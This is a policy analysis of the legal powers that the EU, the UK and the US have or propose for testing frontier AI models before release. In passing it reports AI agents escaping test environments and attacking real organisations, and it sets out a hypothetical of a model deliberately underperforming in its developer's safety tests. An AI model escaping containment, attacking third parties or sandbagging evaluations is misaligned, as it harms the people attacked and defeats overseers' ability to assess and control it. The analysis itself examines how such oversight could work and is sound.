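It is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission test models before launch, which is when the institutes most want to test them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is "placed on the market or put into service" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers are using for research or prototyping before they reach the market (text reproduced by SpringLex). On a strict reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, so the Commission has no power to evaluate it.

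This reading fits the kind of law the Act is. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it as "product legislation". Such laws usually apply when a company offers something to customers. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, which is to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening experiments that might never lead to a product.

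The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model. This requirement suggests that the Act covers models before launch, although early notice could simply give officials time to prepare.

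Apollo Research offers a middle position, arguing that the exemption covers only work before any deployment, such as training and experiments. The Act could then apply once a company uses a model internally, or once people in the EU use its output. Since developers often use new models in their own work before selling them, this reading could let the Commission test some models before launch. But Apollo acknowledges that uncertainties remain.

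Two other provisions might help the Commission, but neither settles the question. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and the agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and neither company had planned the attacks.

The July regulation also lets the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. This implies that a company can break the rules before releasing a model. But the Commission wrote the regulation to implement the Act and cannot use it to give itself powers that the Act does not grant.

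The Commission's case seems reasonably strong for a model that a company's staff already use in their daily work, and much weaker for one that is still in training. The Court of Justice may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, the AI Office will need one of the reasons in Article 92 for each evaluation. The Act does not provide for routine testing of every new frontier model before release.

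### The first requests, and the planned investigations

Two days before its powers began, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It then asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia how they secured their models, whether they allowed independent testing and how they monitored models after release. In late August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described these requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

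In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A voluntary tester could also have asked for more, but the companies could legally have refused. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threat of a fine produced fuller answers.

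On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

These investigations would probably test the research exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act applied at all, because both incidents happened during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic must manage the risks of the models they have on the European market. The dispute is likely to be over whether that duty extends to experiments with unreleased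 models.

The Commission also depends on companies to report their own incidents. According to Soares, the EU has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. A reporting duty is of limited use if a company can miss a report for months before anyone acts.

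### What the law cannot supply

The Commission needs staff who can use the access it demands. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36, far fewer than AISI has. McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, although these figures may overlap. Christoph cites a report in which the research group Pour Demain called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the AI Office would struggle to evaluate several frontier models in depth at once, even if every developer handed over its weights on request.

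Outside experts could help, but Christoph points out that very few people are qualified to assess frontier models. The Scientific Panel's 60 members serve mainly as advisers and cannot replace a permanent team that has built its own tests and practised using them. The AI Office might therefore want help from AISI, which has the staff but no legal right to test models in the EU.

A company can also obey the law without being helpful. Article 91 lets lawyers answer requests on a company's behalf, which is what supporters of voluntary testing fear. The Commission's preference for informal discussions may preserve some goodwill if companies believe that what they say won't later be used against them.

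The EU's attempts to get access to Claude Mythos show how much it depended on developers' goodwill before the Commission's powers took effect in August. Officials spent months seeking access before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. BlockPort's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* quotes a Commission spokesman contrasting Anthropic with OpenAI, which had offered access on its own initiative. Anthropic agreed less than two months before the powers took effect. The approaching deadline might have influenced the company, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

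A right to test also does not guarantee that the public will learn the results. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, and the July regulation requires outside experts to protect confidential information. A legal right makes it less risky for testers to be candid, but experts working for the Commission may not be free to publish at all.

The Commission also has political reasons for restraint. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. An official who found a serious fault in an American model would not risk losing access to the next one, but might have to persuade superiors that publishing the finding or restricting the model was worth a trade dispute. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing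 as well as more resources and expertise.

A developer could avoid much of the Act by not releasing a model in Europe. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so because of the Commission's new powers, and abandoning such a large market would be expensive. Delaying a European launch by a few weeks would cost much less. If the Act applies only to models on the EU market, a company could release a model in America first, and the Commission would have no right to test it during the weeks when early warnings are most useful. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos 5.1 to American organisations may have had this effect, whatever the reason for it.

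US export rules could also conflict with a Commission demand for access. If the Commerce Department issued another order like the one it sent Anthropic in June while the Commission was demanding access to the same model, the company might have to choose between breaking American export rules and risking a European fine.

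## The UK moves towards legal powers of access

Britain has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to test a model, so AISI still relied on developers' consent when it regained access in October 2026. A week later, the government formally proposed a clause that could make some of that access compulsory. Ministers had promised a law on frontier AI two years earlier and then postponed it.

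### The bill that Starmer's government never introduced

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers planned a short bill that would have made those companies hand over large models for AISI to test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the draft as an attempt to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI without giving up growth. The think tank thought legislation of this kind was needed because many of Britain's existing regulators lacked the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal with AI.

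The bill never reached Parliament. Press reports in 2025, well before AISI lost access to any model, said that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

By February 2026 the government had a different bill in the Commons, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but did not intend it as a law on AI. A minister called it "technology-agnostic" and said the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use, and also through AISI, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. MPs asked again in May, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The minister praised AISI for working with all the frontier companies before they released their models, but promised only to keep the bill's scope under review, according to Parallel Parliament.

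### What changed between July and October

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, brought AI policy closer to the prime minister, but the reorganisation gave AISI no new powers. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, Narayan began attending Cabinet as minister for AI, and a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reported directly to Burnham.

That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, who had told MPs in 2023 that companies could walk away from the Bletchley agreement. She considered it a clear conflict of interest that Clifford had taken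 what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chairman of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She did not suggest that he had influenced AISI, but a legal right to test models would not address such ties between officials and developers.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported the same day that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. The public did not yet know that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and Politico did not reveal the White House's request until 24 September. Interest in new powers therefore probably began with the summer's incidents, although the loss of access may have strengthened the case for them.

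Ministers kept their options open for another month. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions". On 12 October he promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (quoted in Woollacott, 2026).

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) said that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their products. He suggested three ways to strengthen the bill: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing the risks that AI creates across organisations, and making sure that investigators could learn from AI incidents. He did not ask for a right to test models before release.

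Narayan instead presented AISI's renewed access as a success for diplomacy. British officials had worked on it with the companies and the American government, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers were pursuing access through negotiation and using legislation mainly to respond to incidents. This may explain why the clause they tabled a week later did not simply give AISI a right to test models.

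### What the new clause would do

The bill updates 2018 regulations that set cyber security duties for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a covered organisation would have 24 hours to report a significant incident and 72 hours to give a fuller account. It would have to report some breaches even if its service kept running, which is useful for AI incidents because an agent can enter a system without visibly disrupting it.

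It was unclear whether the original bill covered AI developers. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. She said she wanted to find out whether the definition already included AI models and agents.

On 19 October the government tabled its own clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the clause's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. After consultation with industry, ministers would use powers in the act to make detailed rules, known as secondary legislation.

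In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) gave a much broader account of the clause. She wrote that it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, and that companies that refused could face sanctions.

Both accounts could be right, because a clause can grant broad powers that a government means to use for a narrow purpose. The later rules would decide how much testing took place. A government concerned mainly with incidents could write rules that allow only investigations after one has occurred, and a later government could use the same clause to require routine testing.

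Smith thought a developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model. As introduced in November 2025, the bill let regulators designate a supplier as critical only if a failure could disrupt an essential service and significantly affect the economy or daily life. An electricity company's use of a chatbot to draft letters would probably not make the chatbot's developer a critical supplier, but the case would be much stronger if the company used an AI agent to help run the grid. Smith's reading is therefore plausible for some large developers, but not for every developer whose model is used in an essential service.

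The critical-supplier route may not cover unreleased models, because it depends on a British organisation already using something the developer makes, and nobody outside the company uses a model before its release. A regulator might argue that a company supplying today's model to the electricity grid must also show that the model's replacement is safe. That argument would be weaker for a company with no important British customers, or for an experimental model that the company did not plan to sell. Unless the rules explicitly cover unreleased models, the government could face the same dispute as the European Commission over when its power begins.

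The bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. AI developers might face similar fines, although the rules on AI could set different penalties. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) lists separate clauses on demanding information, fines, and enforcement and appeals. A company that objected to a demand could therefore appeal, unlike Anthropic in June, which had to negotiate with the officials who had stopped its models.

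The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December. AISI's access to models depends on developers' consent until the bill becomes law and ministers have written the rules.

### Arguments over the clause

The government's best argument is that, in these incidents, companies were slow to notice what their agents had done and foreign victims learned of it late. Narayan warned that an attack like the one on Australia's health system, in which an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain. If British officials had to wait for a company to volunteer its records after such an attack, the company would control much of what they learned about its mistake.

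This supports a power to investigate more clearly than a power to test. After an incident, an investigator needs logs, internal messages and access to the model involved. AISI mostly wants access to a model before its launch, when nothing has gone wrong yet and a company can more easily argue that there is nothing to investigate.

Smith objected on grounds of scrutiny and cost. The government had added the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial amendments, and she expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. Parliament had more time than she expected, because the bill went back to the Commons a month later. But her complaint about scrutiny still has force, because the rules that matter most to developers would be set in secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject.

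Smith also feared that companies would launch their models later in Britain, or not at all. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK delays happened before Britain had any power to test models, so they cannot show what such a power would do. The higher EU figure fits her view that regulation slows releases, but other EU digital laws could account for it.

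A delay could harm security as well as business. Narayan told Parliament that two government pilot schemes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If attackers abroad had a better model than British defenders for even a few weeks, a testing rule could leave the country more exposed. A short test with a fixed deadline would carry much less of this risk than one that officials could extend indefinitely.

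Some in the security industry thought the plans did not go far enough, or worried about how ministers would carry them out. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta wanted ministers to consider kill switches for rogue agents. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks said that compulsory reporting would work only if companies monitored their agents as they ran, since several had discovered breaches months late. She also warned that much would depend on how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". A company that could decide for itself whether its model counted as frontier would keep much of its current freedom.

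### What the Commons committee recommended

The day after Narayan's speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs then put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and government officials. They also planned to assess the new protections proposed for the bill.

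The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in the British system, the second being a "lack of statutory powers for model access". The MPs praised what AISI had achieved through cooperation, but pointed out that cooperation could not guarantee early access to models, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety.

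That last problem would remain even if AISI could demand access to every model. Suppose AISI tested a model and judged it dangerous, while the developer's own tests said it was safe. With only a right of access, AISI could publish a warning but could not stop the launch. The committee therefore treated the lack of power to restrict or halt a release as a separate gap. Another gap was that developers did not have to prove a model was safe before releasing it. If they did, a company that kept testers out would find it harder to launch.

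The list also includes better protection for whistleblowers, which would give officials information without needing the company's consent. An engineer who knew that managers had ignored a warning could tell a regulator, who would then know which documents to demand. Staff may also know about dangerous behaviour during training that a test of the finished model would not reveal.

The committee listed model access as a gap a month after the government tabled its clause. The MPs may have thought the clause was too narrow to fill the gap, or they may have been describing existing law, since the bill had not passed. They wanted much more than an addition to a cyber security bill, and asked for a strategy that combined targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

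### Should the testers have the power to compel?

Some peers had considered giving the powers to AISI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment linked to a proposed clause entitled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", according to UK Parliament. AISI's staff know which version of a model to ask for and can tell when a company has supplied a less useful one. If they could issue demands themselves, they would not lose days just before a launch explaining the problem to another agency.

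Supporters of consent-based testing worry that developers' engineers might stop talking to any tester with enforcement powers. The committee said that both voluntary cooperation and AISI's access to talent must be protected. Turning researchers into enforcers could damage both.

The July incident is another reason to keep enforcement separate from AISI, whose own badly supervised test allowed agents to attack real people and organisations. If AISI had also enforced the rules on such incidents, it would have had to investigate itself. A separate regulator could have examined both AISI's mistakes and the models' behaviour.

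An AISI with enforcement powers might also become less candid about its own earlier judgements. If it had allowed a launch and later found a serious flaw in the model, publishing the flaw would show that it had made a mistake. A tester with no say over the launch would have less reason to withhold the finding.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, shows how Britain could separate the two jobs. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can send a company a notice stating what information it wants, why and by when. It can require a platform to run a test while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. If a question needs special expertise, Ofcom can appoint an outside "skilled person" to write a report, and the company must cooperate and pay. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, a court can order payment companies or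 internet providers to stop serving the company.

An AI regulator could use AISI as its skilled person, so the company could not choose a more lenient tester. The regulator would issue a notice naming the model, requiring a version with the safeguards off and setting the number of days for testing. AISI would run the tests and report its findings. If the company supplied the wrong version, AISI would tell the regulator, which would decide whether to impose a fine, so the researchers would not have to threaten the company themselves.

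| | AISI holds the powers | A regulator holds them and calls on AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before a launch | Faster, because the testers issue the demand | Slower, unless the two bodies agree a procedure in advance |
| Conversations with engineers | Likely to become more guarded | Easier to protect, if AISI does not pass everything on |
| Technical judgement | In the same body as enforcement | The regulator needs some experts of its own |
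| Mistakes by AISI | AISI investigates itself | The regulator can investigate |
| Effect of a company's refusal | AISI can begin a case | AISI reports the refusal and the regulator can begin a case |

Separating AISI from the regulator works only if the law specifies what AISI must report to it. Engineers will treat AISI as an enforcer if it passes on every conversation, but the regulator will not know when to act if AISI passes on nothing. A sensible rule would require AISI to report refusals, obstruction and serious dangers, and let it keep ordinary technical discussions to itself. Developers would then know in advance which remarks could have legal consequences.

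Britain would also have to decide which regulator to use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many regulators dealt with some of the harms of AI, but none coordinated the work. The cyber security rules are divided by sector, so a model used by power companies, hospitals and water companies could face separate demands from several regulators. A single body responsible for frontier models would be easier for developers to deal with and would give AISI one partner.

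The regulator would need to be independent of ministers too. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and was one of the bodies that issued the government's October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). A minister who controlled the power to compel a test could quietly decline to use it during trade talks with the US. An independent regulator could more easily resist pressure to hold back, and a minister who wanted to stop it would more likely have to do so publicly.

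### When Washington objects

The committee's own report contains the strongest objection to a British law, which is that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament can write a law that applies worldwide, but Britain still needs a way to enforce it.

Ofcom has already had difficulty enforcing its demands on a company abroad. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a demand for information. The site's lawyer said it would not pay, and 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. But 4chan had little to lose in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, staff and customers in the country, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so they would find it much harder to ignore a fine.

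An example with invented numbers shows how the threat of losing access to the British market could persuade a developer to accept testing. Suppose a developer earns £40 billion a year, £1.2 billion of it from Britain. A British test would cost it £50 million in staff time and delay. If it refused, it would be fined 4% of turnover, or £1.6 billion, and lose a year of British sales. The developer would accept the test because refusing would cost it £2.8 billion.

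Suppose the White House tells the developer not to cooperate, and the developer fears that disobeying would lose it a year of American sales, worth £20 billion. It should refuse the British test if it thinks the chance of losing those sales is above about 14%, since 14% of £20 billion is £2.8 billion. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might well put the chance that high. British law could therefore overcome a developer's own reluctance quite easily, but would often fail if the American government were determined to stop the test.

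The effect of a British legal duty would depend on how Washington objected. The White House's request in September was informal, and British law did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to provide their models. If it had, they could have replied that withholding the models would break the law in a country where they did business. The White House might still have insisted, but it would have had to ask them openly to break an ally's law, which is more awkward than asking them to postpone a voluntary test. A formal export order would be different, because a developer that disobeyed it would be breaking American law.

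Britain could reduce the conflict by making the test a condition of selling a model there. An American company could not supply a model to British customers until it had given AISI, for example, 15 working days to test it, but the law would not order the company to send a model abroad. If the US government banned all foreign access, the company could not sell the model in Britain anyway, so the two laws would not conflict. They would conflict only if American officials let British businesses use the model but refused to let the British government test it, which would be difficult to justify on security grounds.

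Such a law would not have helped AISI with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It also could not protect Britain from attackers using a model elsewhere, or from an agent that escaped from an American company's test. AISI would still need developers' agreement to get early access for these risks. But if a developer launched a model in both countries at once, a condition of sale would give AISI a right to the testing time it had risked losing because of the White House's request.

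The threat to keep a model out of Britain is also less credible if Britain badly needs that model. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, and pointed to recent American restrictions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Smith says Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own to fall back on. If officials blocked the best American model, British companies and cyber defenders would suffer at once, while the developer would lose only a small part of its revenue. The developer would know this when deciding whether to defy the threat.

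Narayan told MPs that Britain should build "leverage in the stack", meaning a strong position in some of the technologies that AI depends on, rather than try to produce all of them at home. According to UK Parliament's transcript, the chair then asked how to reduce the risks of relying on the United States after the recent delays. AISI is itself a source of leverage because American companies and agencies use its findings. But that leverage lasts only while they find AISI useful, and a tester valued for its usefulness has some of the same reasons to stay agreeable as one that depends on consent.

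Britain would have more influence if it acted with other countries. The EU has a much larger market and a legal right to test models, but it has few testers. AISI has the testers but lacks the legal right. If Britain and the EU both accepted the same AISI evaluation, a developer that refused it would risk its sales in both markets. The Commons committee also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. A convention that included the United States could stop an American administration from withdrawing AISI's access by informal request, but the United States would first have to agree to it.

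## American laws and bills: audits, subpoenas and compulsory testing

An American testing law would be harder to escape than a British or European one, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law. Three states had laws that made developers disclose information about their safety work, and members of Congress had proposed three measures that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. Under this mix of laws and proposals, officials could demand documents and testimony, require an audit, or have someone test the model, and they would learn different things from each.

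### What each power would find

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can complete 15% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, when the true figure with safeguards off is 60%. Officials with subpoena power could obtain the company's test results and internal messages and question its staff. An auditor would compare the company's conduct with a standard, often the company's own safety framework. Testers would run the tasks themselves on a version of the model with safeguards off.

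The best power to use depends on why the published figure is too low:

| Reason for the low figure | Documents and testimony | Audit | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company measured 60% and published a lower figure obtained with safeguards on | Reveals the 60% and who knew | Reveals it if the auditor checks the report against the raw results | Reveals the ability, but not the concealment |
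| The company never tested with safeguards off | Shows that nobody ran the test | Shows whether the company's own rules required it | Reveals the ability |
| The model deliberately underperformed in the company's tests | Reveals nothing unless staff had suspicions | Reveals nothing unless staff had suspicions | May reveal the ability, if testers have deep enough access |

Documents are the best evidence that a company misled the public. Demanding them is also cheap, since it takes more lawyers than scientists. But staff who expect such demands may stop writing down awkward results. A test can find an ability that the company missed, but it takes weeks of scarce specialists' time. If the testers fail to draw out the ability, their results would wrongly support the 15% figure.

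A company could pass an audit without testing its model with the safeguards off if its own framework never promised that test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found this weakness in an audit that OpenAI had proposed. The audit would check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete.

The powers to demand a company's records and to test its models work better together. Testers who had read the company's internal results would know which tasks to try first, and would notice if the company had given them a weaker version of the model.

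### What the state laws let officials see

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency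 in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

The law gives officials one way to learn about models before release. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A summary could cover an unreleased model, but the company decides which tests to run and writes the summary itself.

The developer in the example might have broken California's SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would need a reason to suspect the 15% figure, and an employee could provide one under the law's whistleblower protections. Investigators could then subpoena the test results under the state's general investigative powers. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep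 the full version for five years, so investigators could request it.

New York gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline would help officials respond to an agent that had escaped from a test, but not find an understated ability that had not yet caused an incident.

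Illinois goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. IAPP's *A view from DC*, written for an association of privacy professionals, also identifies the audit as the law's main distinguishing feature. An auditor might well discover that the company had measured 60%. But developers release several models a year, so an annual audit could come months after people had started using that model.

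None of the three laws gives a state official the right to test a model before release. If a company denied a safety institute access because the institute had criticised it, these laws would not restore that access. SB 53 might make the company's excuse easier to check, because it requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model.

### How the federal proposals developed

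In 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill did not become law.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a much gentler draft, the Great American AI Act. Its federal testing programme was voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. It did require large developers to be audited twice a year by independent verification organisations, private bodies that would need a licence to assess AI companies.

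Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of this draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place further duties on the developers that spend the most on AI. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment by emergency order.

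Pressure for stronger rules grew after the summer's hacking incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary openness would go "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for mandatory independent audits. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were by then working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws.

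Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill the company circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

### The three proposals of December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly over who tests a model and whether the developer must wait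 for approval:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| What developers must accept | An outside assessment, but no binding federal safety standards | An outside assessment and a licence for each advanced model | Government testing before internal use or release, and federal safety standards |
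| Can the government block a release? | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, because every release needs approval | Yes, if the risk seems unacceptable |
| Likely result if testing runs late | The release goes ahead unless the government intervenes | The model waits for approval | The model waits for its test |

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss late tests, so the last row shows the likely result, inferred from each proposal's design. A deadline in a proposal's final text could reverse that result.

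The SAFE AI Act would do the most to free testers from needing developers' consent. A company could not refuse the government's evaluators or choose friendlier ones. The law would also require tests before internal use, which would avoid much of the European dispute over whether officials can test a model before a company puts it on the market. The testing rule might still not cover an agent that escaped during training, but evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to hear about it.

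The draft would also let CAISI set limits on how fast a developer's models could improve, and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. To enforce such limits, CAISI would have to measure a model repeatedly during development, so it would need much more access than a two-week test before launch requires.

The proposal's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, routine testing might not start until September 2028.

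Schiff and Trahan would rely on private verifiers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this choice, arguing that nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. Good independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, that depend on the access they can negotiate. On this view, licensing verifiers would attract money and talent to the science of testing. It could also give evaluators a legal basis for the access they now have to request.

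Khan doubts that the government needs a new private industry to assess about five frontier developers. Licensed assessors make more sense where there are too many companies for officials to inspect. Government testers could be quicker to set up, could work more closely with classified information and would not take fees from the companies they judged.

If developers choose and pay licensed verifiers, they could still favour lenient ones, as the factories did in Gujarat. The July version of the FRONTIER Act called for rules on conflicts of interest and openness about funding, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those rules would help readers judge a report but do less to protect an honest verifier than if the regulator assigned the work.

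Schiff had argued for monitors inside AI companies before he introduced his bill. In September, he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was needed to make such monitoring compulsory for every company. A legal duty would stop developers from ending an embedded assessment or letting it lapse.

All three proposals were far from becoming law. Bills that have not passed when the Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act had formal support from both parties, and it had a single Republican backer. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

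Without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. This set a deadline for a promise that six companies had already made in September's accord, but it did not give CAISI or AISI the right to test any models.

### When a deadline lets the model through

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make testing compulsory but give it little force. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough expertise and capacity. It could recommend changes but could not block a launch. If it missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

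The Khan markup, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through this blueprint provision by provision and concludes that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose the law allows 30 working days for a test and CAISI has two teams, each needing 20 days per test. If four developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two tests on day 20 and the other two on day 40. The last two models could launch on day 30 with their tests half finished.

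With four teams, CAISI would finish every test on time. Khan therefore suggests matching its funding to the number of evaluations or, failing that, replacing automatic permission with a short extension. In the example, ten extra working days would be enough. An unlimited extension would better protect the public from a dangerous model, but it could delay a harmless one indefinitely because the government had hired too few people.

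The draft Great American AI Act implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the most it could receive in fiscal 2026. Khan expects specialists' pay and secure classified computers to strain even this budget more than running the tests would. Higher funding would also take time to produce results, because CAISI would first have to hire more testers.

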